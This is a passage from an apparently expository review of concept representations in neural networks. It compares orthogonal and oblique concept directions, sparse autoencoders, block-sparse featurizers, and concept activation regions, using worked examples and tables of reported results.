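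We can make c₁ and c₂ orthogonal without losing any information. If we replace each activation with its two oblique coordinates, c₁ becomes (1, 0) and c₂ becomes (0, 1). If a class score is a weighted sum of the activations, we can adjust the weights so that every score stays the same. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions even if the angle between the concepts is 53 degrees in one and 90 degrees in the other. The angle matters for noise and for methods that use projections, but it doesn't affect what a linear final layer can compute.

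Chen and colleagues use this freedom to build orthogonal concepts into a network. Their concept whitening module replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each channel separately. The module works in two steps:

1. It whitens the activations by subtracting their average and transforming them so that all channels have the same variance and no two are correlated.
2. It rotates the result so that example pictures of each named concept have the highest possible average on that concept's axis.

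The rotation doesn't undo the whitening, because whitened activations stay white however we rotate them. When Chen and colleagues added the module to trained image classifiers, the networks matched their original accuracy after training for one more pass through the data. The researchers could then see how a concept develops from layer to layer. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours.

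However, whitening requires the axes to be uncorrelated even if the concepts are not. If airplanes and sky often appear together, their two axes can't both match their concepts exactly. The mismatch is small for moderate correlations. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, two uncorrelated axes can each still have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own concept. If the concepts' correlation is 0.9, this falls to 0.85.

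The method also changes the network. This suits a developer who wants a model that is easier to inspect, but not an auditor who has to explain a model as it is. Evidence that a network performs well with orthogonal concepts doesn't show that other networks use them.

### Orthogonal between attributes, oblique within them

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) group concepts into attributes, such as colour or shape. An object has one value of each attribute, so a red object can also be a sphere but can't also be blue. They propose that concepts from different attributes should be orthogonal, while concepts within an attribute need not be.

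The idea came from an experiment with computer-generated pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes. For each concept, Stein and colleagues averaged the activations of the model CLIP over the pictures showing it, then subtracted the average over all pictures. The colour vectors were roughly orthogonal to the shape vectors but not to one another. The same pattern appeared for the colours and sizes of birds in photographs, and for the topics and truth of written statements.

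An example with two colours and two shapes shows why this might happen. The average activations for red spheres, red cubes, blue spheres and blue cubes are the corners of a four-sided figure. The colour direction runs from the middle of the blue side to the middle of the red side, and the shape direction runs from the middle of the cube side to the middle of the sphere side. The two directions are at right angles exactly when the figure's diagonals are equally long, as in a rectangle. This means the average for red spheres must be as far from the average for blue cubes as the average for red cubes is from the average for blue spheres.

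Stein and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the vector for each combination, such as "red sphere", is drawn independently from a normal distribution with the same spread in all directions. In high dimensions, such points are all nearly the same distance apart, so the diagonals are nearly equal in length and concepts from different attributes are almost orthogonal.

Subtracting the overall average makes the concept vectors within an attribute add up to zero. Two colours then point in opposite directions, and three can be 120 degrees apart, but they can't all be orthogonal. The amounts of the three colours are also no longer unique, because adding one unit of each doesn't change the sum.

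The proof relies only on averaging and the number of dimensions. Its main assumption is strange for this purpose, because if the vectors for red spheres and red cubes are independent, they have no redness in common. The theorem also doesn't show that the two properties are necessary for concepts to combine, although Stein and colleagues write that they are. By their definition, concepts combine if the vector for the combination is a weighted sum of the separate vectors, and c₁ + c₂ is such a sum whatever the angle between c₁ and c₂.

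A second proof, meant to show that orthogonal concepts always rank combinations correctly, has a gap. Suppose a red sphere scores 0.5 for "red" and 0.3 for "sphere", while a red cube scores 0.9 and 0.2. Each concept can still separate the pictures that show it from those that don't. But the scores add up to 0.8 for the sphere and 1.1 for the cube, so the cube ranks higher as a "red sphere". The case for orthogonal attributes therefore rests on the measurements, which cover three small datasets.

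### Searching one attribute at a time

Stein and colleagues developed Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE) to find such concepts without labels. It looks for a small subspace in which the activations form clear clusters, alternating between clustering the activations within the current subspace and adjusting the subspace to make the clusters more distinct. Each cluster's centre becomes a concept, and together the clusters should represent one attribute, such as colour. CCE then removes this subspace from all the activations and searches what remains for the next attribute. The subspaces for different attributes are therefore orthogonal, but the concepts within each can lie at any angle to each other.

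Stein and colleagues compared the discovered concepts with the averages of labelled examples, using cosine similarity. They also tested whether a linear model could recognise combinations such as "red sphere" from the scores for the separate concepts, where 1 is a perfect result:

| Dataset | Similarity: PCA | Similarity: k-means | Similarity: CCE | Combinations: PCA | Combinations: k-means | Combinations: CCE |
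|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.580 | 0.728 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Birds | 0.503 | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.663 | 0.651 | 0.648 |
| Statements | 0.459 | 0.648 | 0.804 | 0.467 | 0.551 | 0.545 |

CCE's concepts were closest to the labelled ones on all three datasets. On coloured shapes, dictionary learning and a form of NMF recognised spheres perfectly but were much worse at recognising red objects. Removing one attribute before searching for the next probably helps, because a dominant attribute can no longer obscure a weaker one.

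The advantage is less clear for combinations of concepts, which CCE is designed to handle. CCE did no better than k-means on birds and statements. A second measure is the error when each activation is rebuilt from the right concepts. CCE had the lowest error of the discovery methods on all three datasets, but the margin was large only for coloured shapes.

When Stein and colleagues used the discovered concepts for classification, CCE led on three of four datasets by less than one percentage point and came third on the other. It is also slow, taking more than two hours on a set of news articles, compared with 26 seconds for k-means. The user has to choose the number of attributes and the number of concepts in each. In the coloured-shapes test, the chosen number of concepts per attribute matched the true number.

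CCE also needs balanced data. As Stein and colleagues removed more red objects from the pictures, CCE's "red" resembled the labelled concept less. They also note that some meanings don't combine by addition. For example, "hot dog" doesn't mean a dog that is hot.

### Was orthogonal MCD a fair test?

In the deletion test on ResNet50v2, MCD-SSC-ortho found only one relevant concept per class. This seemed to be direct evidence against orthogonal concepts, but it may have resulted from how Vielhaben and colleagues made the subspaces orthogonal. They first pick the subspace with the highest completeness score on its own. They then rotate each remaining subspace until it is at right angles to the ones already chosen, add the one that raises the score most, and repeat.

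We can apply these steps to c₁, c₂ and the class weights (2, 0.8). Alone, c₁ covers 86 per cent of the squared weight vector and c₂ covers 73 per cent, so the procedure picks c₁ first. It then rotates c₂ to (0, 1), which adds only 14 per cent. The concept picked first is credited with everything the two have in common, so the other looks unimportant.

Small differences can also change the order. If the class weights are (2, 1.2) instead, c₂ comes first and covers 86 per cent, which leaves 14 per cent for c₁. The two concepts swap roles, although the oblique coordinates change only from 1.4 and 1 to 1.1 and 1.5.

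A symmetric method would treat both concepts equally by turning them away from each other by the same angle. In the example, each turns by 18 degrees, to about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). These concepts are just as orthogonal as before, but for the weights (2, 0.8) they cover 58 and 42 per cent, so both now matter.

The deletion test probably made the problem worse, because it assigns each part of a photograph to the concept with the strongest activation there. Suppose two one-dimensional concepts are 30 degrees apart, and one position shows only the second. After the rotation, the activation at that position has a length of 0.87 along the first concept and 0.5 along the second, so the test wrongly assigns the position to the first. This happens whenever the original angle is below 45 degrees. It could explain why the orthogonal methods failed to separate the golden retriever's head from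 the rest of its fur.

The failure is therefore mainly evidence against making concepts orthogonal one after another. PCA has a similar bias, because its first component captures as much of the variation as possible. Vielhaben and colleagues mention clustering methods that look for orthogonal subspaces from the start, but did not test any.

A symmetric method would still distort closely related concepts. If two concept directions are 10 degrees apart, each would have to turn by 40 degrees, and neither would then represent its original concept well. The distortion comes from requiring the directions to be orthogonal, so no choice of method can avoid it.

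### Training an embedding towards orthogonality

*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) tested more directly whether orthogonal concepts combine better. The paper distinguishes two reasons why the directions for two concepts may overlap. The network may encode them in non-orthogonal directions, or the concepts may often occur together, so that the examples used to estimate one direction also contain the other concept.

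Suppose a network encodes "airplane" as (1, 0) and "sky" as (0, 1), and half of the photographs show an airplane. Sky appears in 80 per cent of the airplane photographs and 20 per cent of the rest. The average activation with an airplane minus the average without one is (1, 0.6), and the same calculation for "sky" gives (0.6, 1). These estimates are 28 degrees apart, although the concepts are orthogonal. Pattern-based CAVs have this weakness. Zhou and Gerych make the same objection to concept whitening, which also fits each axis to the average of its examples.

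Their solution is to estimate all the directions at once with ridge regression, which measures the effect of each concept while holding the other labelled concepts constant. In the example, this recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) if the penalty on large values is small. The method can't correct for unlabelled concepts.

Zhou and Gerych applied this to SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, and 256 visual concepts labelled by a language model. They left SigLIP 2 unchanged and trained small networks, called adapters, to convert its output into 256 numbers. All the adapters learned to match images with captions, and some had an additional goal. In ConceptBasis, the additional goal is to make the directions from the regression more orthogonal.

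To test whether concepts combine, they added up the scores for ten attributes of a photograph and used the total to search for it among 278 photographs of unfamiliar objects. The last column shows how often the right photograph was in the top five, where guessing would give 0.018. Overlap is the root-mean-square cosine between directions, which is 0 if they are all orthogonal:

| Additional goal of the adapters | Source of the directions | Overlap | Right photograph in top five |
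|---|---|---|---|
| None | Group averages | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| None | Regression | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| None | Regression, then exact orthogonalisation | 0 | 0.657 |
| Separate the group averages | Group averages | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| Separate the group averages | Regression | 0.109 | 0.518 |
| Separate the regression directions (ConceptBasis) | Regression | 0.057 | 0.728 |
| Find photographs from their attributes | Regression | 0.104 | 0.822 |

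Replacing the directions with the closest orthogonal set raised the score from 0.575 to 0.657 without changing the embedding (the 256 numbers for each image). Training the embedding towards orthogonality raised it to 0.728, with almost no effect on ordinary matching between images and captions. Both comparisons support orthogonality for this task.

But low overlap doesn't guarantee a good result. The exactly orthogonal directions did worse than ConceptBasis, whose directions overlap by 0.057, about as much as random directions in 256 dimensions would (0.063). Adapters trained on the retrieval task scored best, with nearly twice the overlap of ConceptBasis.

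The scores in this experiment are also projections, which double-count what concepts share when the concepts are oblique. A dual basis would avoid this, but the study did not test one. It might not have worked well, because 256 oblique directions in 256 dimensions could be nearly linearly dependent, and some dual directions would then amplify noise heavily. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement requires orthogonal concepts and how much could come from a better way of scoring oblique ones.

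The overlapping group averages were better at recognising one concept at a time, scoring 0.907 compared with 0.868 for ConceptBasis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including some sky in a direction for "airplane" makes it better for detecting airplanes, because sky is evidence for an airplane, but worse for adding or removing them.

### Learning both directions of an oblique concept

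*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, by Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), describes a way to read concepts separately even when their directions are not orthogonal. It drops the 2023 method's requirement that detectors be orthogonal and learns two directions per concept: an encoding direction, which adds the concept to an activation, and a decoding direction, which is used to detect it.

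The method pushes each decoding direction to be orthogonal to the encoding directions of all the other concepts, as in a dual basis. It also assumes that activations contain distractors, components unrelated to any concept, which the decoding directions should filter out.

Doumanoglou and colleagues found that the old orthogonality requirement had also prevented useless solutions. Without it, several detectors could converge to the same direction, or one could respond to every patch. They therefore penalized detectors that respond too often and gave more weight to patches that activate many detectors at once.

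One method estimates a concept's encoding direction by measuring how the activations change as the reading for that concept rises. It uses only patches in which the concept is present. Including other patches would let mutually exclusive concepts distort the estimate. For example, the reading for "tree" tends to fall whenever the reading for "car" rises.

The method recovered the encoding directions almost perfectly on artificial data with three oblique concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. Its readings had a typical error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 5, which rose to 0.31 without the penalty that keeps decoding directions at right angles to the other concepts. The data matched the method's assumptions, so these results only show how it performs under good conditions.

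In real classifiers, the penalty mattered much less. Even without it, the decoding directions were nearly at right angles to the other concepts, probably because most pairs of directions are in spaces with so many dimensions. To check the pairs, Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images to strengthen a detector's response and recorded how the activations moved. For about 90 per cent of the concepts in two networks, the cosine similarity between this movement and the encoding direction was above 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is far better than chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

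They also counted how many different labelled concepts each method could detect in a 512-channel layer of ResNet18. The new method detected up to 269, single channels 204, and PCA 63. The channels and PCA's directions are both orthogonal sets, yet the channels detected about three times as many concepts. PCA's detectors used a different threshold, which may explain some of this gap. Still, the gap between the two orthogonal sets was larger than the gap between the channels and the new method's directions, which are not orthogonal.

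## How many dimensions does a concept need?

In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found this circle, another for the months and, in GPT-2, a third for the years of the twentieth century (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). A circle spans two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it.

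Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't prove that a concept is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split either way. Knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates aren't independent, and they do occur together, since both are nonzero for most points.

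Engels and colleagues found such features by grouping the directions of an SAE by cosine similarity, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the principal components of the rebuilt activations. They also altered activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

It is less clear whether the space between the days means anything. On a continuous circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday evening, and Engels and colleagues found that later times moved a day's activation towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy"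 moved them about as far as clock times did. Steering activations along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

The seven states still lie in a plane, and their order is visible only there. But the result weakens the case against representing concepts as single directions. If the points between the days have no meaning, a dictionary with one direction per day would miss little.

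The orientation of a curve in an image is a better example, since curves can have any orientation. Earlier researchers had found channels in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, with gaps between the orientations covered. Gorton (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024) trained SAEs on the early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps. Each SAE direction still covers only a narrow range of orientations, so no single direction represents "curve".

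### Why sparse autoencoders cut a circle into pieces

Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one direction at a time. A direction can rebuild a point to within 0.1 only if the point lies within 5.7 degrees of it. Covering the circle then takes 16 directions, even if codes may be negative so that each direction also covers the opposite side. Halving the allowed error to 0.05 doubles the number to 32. If two directions may be active together, two directions can rebuild every point exactly.

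Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a concept has d dimensions and only k of its directions may be active at once, with k smaller than d, the number of directions needed is at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activations, ε is the largest error allowed, and C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a six-dimensional concept, the exponent is 5, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 32.

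Real SAEs can activate many directions at once, but a penalty on the sum of the codes still favours splitting, much as it favoured an extra direction for the whole dog in the earlier example. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that even when two orthogonal directions already span the circle's plane, adding any other direction in that plane lowers the average loss if the penalty is small enough. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

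### Switching whole blocks on and off

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which give each concept a small group of directions called a block. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few contributions, each of which is a point on a low-dimensional curve or surface, known as a manifold. They also assume that each manifold fits inside a flat subspace with b dimensions. The activation x is then approximately

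x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where D_g contains the b directions of block g, z_g contains their b codes, and the sum runs over the active blocks.

"Dimension" can describe either a curve or the subspace it spans. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, because one angle is enough to locate a point on it, but it spans a two-dimensional subspace. A helix is also a one-dimensional curve, but it spans three dimensions. The block size limits the number of dimensions in the subspace.

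The main difference from how MCD discovers concepts is that a BSF learns its blocks from sums of vectors in different subspaces, whereas MCD's clustering assigns each feature vector to one subspace. In the earlier example of points on a floor and a rising line, adding the floor point (1, 0, 0) to the line point (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives (1, 0.6, 0.8), which lies on neither. MCD can split this vector correctly after it has found both subspaces, but the vector is misleading during the clustering that finds them.

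A BSF selects blocks by the length, or norm, of their codes. Suppose one block has the codes (3, 4) and another has (4.5, 0). Their norms are 5 and 4.5, so a BSF limited to one block keeps the first, with both its codes. An SAE limited to one direction would keep the one with the code 4.5. The norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and the individual codes describe which variety of it is present. Codes may be negative, because a block without negative codes could represent only part of its subspace.

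Finding the best set of blocks exactly is impractical, so Fel and colleagues offer three approximations:

| Variant | How it computes the codes | Which blocks stay on | Directions within a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | With a separately learned encoder | The k blocks with the largest norms | Any angle |
| Grassmannian | By projecting the activation onto each block and multiplying by one learned number | The k blocks with the largest norms | Orthogonal |
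| Group Lasso | With a separately learned encoder | Blocks whose norm exceeds a learned threshold, which it then subtracts from the norm | Any angle |

Requiring orthogonal directions within a block doesn't limit what the block can represent, because every subspace has an orthogonal basis. Different blocks may be oblique to each other in all three variants, so BSFs belong to D4, like MCD. However, the Grassmannian variant projects onto each block separately, which double-counts whatever two active blocks share.

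### Tests with known concepts

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial data. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space, half straight segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, and added four concepts together at a time. For each concept, they chose the block whose activity best predicted when the concept was present, and measured how much of the concept's variance that block reconstructed (R²).

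The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A method given the identities of the active concepts scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored only about 0.53, although it could use as many directions per concept as the concept's subspace had dimensions. A mixture of factor analyzers, which assigns each point to a single region, scored 0.38.

The data matched the BSFs' assumptions exactly, so the test shows that they work if those assumptions hold, not that they hold in real networks. The size of the advantage also depends on the setup. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test with three-dimensional Grassmannian blocks:

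| Method | Concepts occur independently | Some concepts tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, directions grouped after training (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |

Grouping an SAE's directions afterwards, as Engels and colleagues did, therefore makes up part of the difference. The two methods in this test grouped directions based on which were active together, so they did worse when separate concepts often occurred together.

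### Two to four dimensions

On real activations, larger blocks always had lower reconstruction error, so that error can't show how large a block should be. Fel and colleagues therefore measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. The total includes the list of active blocks, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Larger blocks reduce the remaining error but require more codes.

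Listing a few blocks takes fewer bits than listing many separate directions. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing 24 of the 12,288 directions individually takes about 247 bits.

Fel and colleagues applied this measure to the last layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They allowed an error of 20 per cent of the variance, which barely affected classification or segmentation in a separate test. The description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block for the Grassmannian variant and one to three for the vanilla variant, where a single direction was sometimes enough. The researchers consider only the direction of the effect reliable, because description lengths differed little near the best size.

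Fel and colleagues also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each one used. Their main measure was the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest square. If a block's codes vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the stable rank is 3. The average levelled off near 3, and they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are roughly three-dimensional.

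This conclusion depends on the measure of rank. Singular values of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, although all five directions are in use. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight. For 16-dimensional blocks, it was about 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants and just under 3 in the Group Lasso variant. It is safer to conclude that about three directions dominate a typical block and that weaker ones may also matter.

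The number of dimensions also varies between networks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found an average stable rank of about 5.3 for 16-dimensional blocks in MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots.

The curve detectors show how one concept can produce several answers. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block in InceptionV1 that stayed active for every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they divided into simpler circular motions:

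| Turns around its circle for one full turn of the curve | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 12% |

The second motion is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Each motion takes up its own plane, so the three together span six dimensions, which account for 89 per cent of the variance. One angle describes the orientation, but the main circle takes up two dimensions, and most of what the block represents takes up six. When the researchers replaced everything except the main circle with random noise, the second and third motions almost disappeared, so they come from the network, not the analysis.

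### Does a larger unit help?

No comparison between MCD, ACE and their successors changed only the number of dimensions per concept. BSFs make it easier to test that change alone, because a vanilla BSF with one direction per block is a TopK SAE. Researchers can train a BSF with larger blocks and a TopK SAE on the same data with the same procedure, but they still have to decide whether to match the number of active blocks or active directions.

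The robot study compared three-dimensional blocks with SAEs in this way. It searched for the smallest set of features that would make the robot reach for a different object, then tested the set on new scenes. The last two columns show how much of the effect of replacing the activations outright the selected features reproduced:

| What the researchers changed | Blocks needed | SAE directions needed | Effect with blocks | Effect with SAE |
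|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the object's name | 2.2 | 3.5 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| What the model sees | 20.4 | 36.3 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Where the object is | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Blocks reduced the number of features to inspect in two of the three cases. But 20.4 blocks contain about 61 directions, more than the SAE used, and they reproduced less of the effect than the SAE did.

Dalili and Mahdavi made a similar comparison in language models with their method, Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA). SASA also selects blocks by their norm, and adds a penalty that shrinks a block's weaker directions, so blocks can have different numbers of dimensions. They prove that for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution under this objective uses one block that spans exactly the concept's subspace. The proof doesn't extend to activations that contain several concepts.

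SASA was trained on GPT-2 with 4,096 blocks of six directions, 20 of them active at a time, and compared with three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions and a matching limit on active ones. One problem measured was absorption, where a feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature does.

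| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's performance kept when it runs on rebuilt activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Complete absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in families such as weekdays or colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct identification of the family member, such as Tuesday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy in predicting a unit's activity from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

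SASA kept families together much better than SAEs did, but it rebuilt the activations slightly less well, and its blocks were harder to describe in words. The test of family members allowed SASA one block and SAEs at most six directions, which puts an SAE at a disadvantage if it has a separate direction for each of the twelve months.

The effect of block size is clearer when Dalili and Mahdavi compare versions of SASA with different block sizes. Reducing the blocks from six directions to two raised average absorption in families from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to that of the best SAE. For first letters, average absorption rose only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent. Extra dimensions therefore seem to help most with concepts that have many related members.

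They also tested whether Mistral 7B uses the blocks. In prompts where the model was about to name a month, removing the part of the activation in the month block's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Removing other subspaces left it at 84.7 per cent or more. This is good evidence that the block matters to the model, but the model must also have relied on information outside it, because the probability stayed above 40 per cent.

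### Concepts that spread over several blocks

A block can hold a whole concept, but a concept doesn't always end up in one block after training. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on their artificial data from different random starting points. Some concepts fitted into one block, others needed two, and a few weren't recovered even with eight. But every concept fitted into one block in at least one run.

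When a concept split, the two blocks usually represented different parts of its subspace, nearly at right angles to each other. In 83 such pairs tracked through training, both blocks began to respond to the same concept early on, became more alike for a while, and then less so. Changing the number of blocks didn't fix the splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse.

Their repair, Tournament Top-K, changes how a BSF selects blocks during training:

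1. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. It skips a block that overlaps by more than 0.1 with one it has already accepted, and counts a win for the accepted block.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently takes precedence over the other.

This rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on artificial concepts that tended to occur together. But those concepts had random orientations, so their directions rarely overlapped much. In a real network, the concepts of a dog's head and a dog's body may share several directions, and the rule could then suppress one of them. The rule may therefore bring back some of the problems of requiring concepts to be orthogonal.

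Splitting also affects estimates of dimension, since a six-dimensional concept divided between two blocks looks like two three-dimensional ones. Jerpelea and Ananthram found the opposite error, with up to three one-dimensional concepts in a single block. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each concept could have a block of the right size, but every version failed. In DINOv3 and the image-and-text model CLIP, they had to remove several blocks at once to see a clear effect on most of the concepts they tested.

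In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) use labels to keep each concept in one block of directions. They use photographs in which people have outlined objects, and initialize one block per object category from the patches inside the outlines. Training then rewards a block for responding where the object is and for reconstructing the difference between the object's activations and those of its surroundings. Capture is the share of this difference that one block reconstructs.

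With 4,096 blocks of 12 directions in DINOv3, guidance raised Capture from 21.4 to 42.8 per cent and lowered the variance the BSF explained from 80.4 to 76.9 per cent. In a smaller model with 1,024 blocks, going from 8 to 12 directions raised Capture by only 0.8 percentage points. How training organises a block therefore seems to matter more than a few extra directions. Even with guidance, one block rebuilt less than half of what distinguished an object from its surroundings.

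Chang and Krutsylo also asked AI reviewers whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning. The reviewers judged that 93 per cent of pairs did for GGF, and 60 per cent for an ordinary BSF. These judgements measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. GGF also gives up part of the purpose of discovery, because people must first choose and outline the objects. Some of the benefit carried over to categories that the researchers left out of the guidance. One GGF block detected such an object in 66 per cent of the image crops that contained it, compared with 57 per cent for an ordinary BSF, at about the same false-alarm rate.

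### Why did MCD find 44?

MCD's concepts averaged 44 dimensions, more than ten times the two to four that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv3. The studies examined different networks, with layers of 2,048 and 768 dimensions respectively. MCD also divided each class into about five concepts, while the BSFs had thousands of blocks, so we expect MCD's concepts to be broader.

The two numbers also measure different things. MCD counts the principal components it keeps, however weak they are, while the stable rank mostly reflects the strongest directions. Suppose MCD keeps 44 components for a concept, and the first has a singular value 4.6 times as large as each of the others. MCD would then count 44 dimensions, but the stable rank would be 1 + 43/4.6², or about 3.

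Another likely reason, though none of these studies tested it, is that MCD's clusters contain variation from more than one concept. A patch that shows a wheel also shows some road, paint and shadow, and the rest of the photograph influences its activation. MCD puts the whole feature vector in the wheel cluster, so components that PCA keeps may have nothing to do with wheels. A BSF can assign the road and the shadow to other blocks. If this explanation is right, 44 dimensions is too high for the wheel alone. Two to four may be too low if the BSF has split the wheel between blocks. Running both methods on the same layer, with the same measure of rank, would help settle the question.

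### The answer depends on the estimator

Researchers can get different subspaces for a concept even when they have labels for it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for comparing such subspaces. Each uses a linear classifier to test what information is present inside the subspace, or in what remains after removing it:

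| Measure | What the classifier predicts | Where it looks | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept | Inside the subspace | High accuracy |
| Leakage | The concept | Outside the subspace | Low accuracy |
| Purity | Another concept | Inside the subspace | High error |
| Interference | Another concept | Outside the subspace | Low error |

The measures were first applied to gender and profession in BERT, a language model, using short biographies. The subspaces were estimated with an ordinary linear classifier and with LEACE, a method for erasing a concept. Both had near-perfect retention, but a lot of information leaked from the classifier's subspaces and almost none from LEACE's. Two different subspaces can therefore each contain nearly all the information about a concept that a linear classifier can read.

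For example, suppose two channels both record a person's gender, each with its own random noise. Channel 1 may be enough to predict gender accurately, but if we remove it, channel 2 still records gender. Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) leaves only the difference between the channels, in which gender cancels out. Both subspaces have one dimension and high retention, but only the diagonal has low leakage.

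The number of labels can also determine the estimated number of dimensions. Several of these estimators build the subspace from one vector per label, so seven weekdays could give about six dimensions after centring, even if they lie on a circle, which needs only two.

The framework's clearest test of dimension used HuBERT, a speech model. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. Retention was poor and leakage was substantial. When they estimated another 40-dimensional subspace from the test speakers themselves, both measures were close to ideal. The first subspace had captured what distinguished its own 40 speakers rather than what distinguishes speakers in general.

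The researchers then used 1,172 speakers and increased the subspace to as many as 700 dimensions. Retention and leakage steadily improved, but the subspace also took in more information about which speech sounds the speaker was making. No number of dimensions clearly captured everything about the speaker and nothing else, so choosing one would depend on how much missing or unrelated information the researchers were willing to accept.

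## What if concepts are regions or curved surfaces?

Flat subspaces are enough in the last hidden layer of a classifier, because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Even if a concept's activations form a curve, two points on the curve have the same effect on a class score if they lie equally far along the direction of that class's weights.

This argument fails in earlier layers, because the rest of the network is not linear. Suppose the later layers take one activation, a, and compute ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(a − 2). The result peaks at 1 when a = 1 and is 0 whenever a is below 0 or above 2, so the network responds to a region instead of a direction. Within that region, TCAV's directional derivative would be positive for pictures on one side of a = 1 and negative for those on the other, so the TCAV score could be close to 0.5 even though the concept matters.

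### A curved boundary for a named concept

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a flat boundary can fail even in the last hidden layer. Suppose a layer with two channels represents four animals like this:

| Animal | Activation | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

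A linear final layer can identify all four animals, but no straight line separates the striped ones from the others, so a linear CAV for "striped" is of little use.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the line with a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. The concept density at a point is the point's average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the other examples. With the kernel exp(−distance²), the density is about 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra, −0.48 at the lion and the cow, and 0 in the middle. The concept activation region is roughly where the density is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary using only some of the examples, which is faster for large sets.

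They tested this on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 examples of each concept and 200 counterexamples. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than a linear one on new examples, and its lead was largest in the last layers. Earlier layers often have far more dimensions than there are examples, which makes it easier to find a flat boundary.

The counterpart of the TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of pictures in which people had marked the concept:

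| Dataset | Correlation for the region score | Correlation for the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
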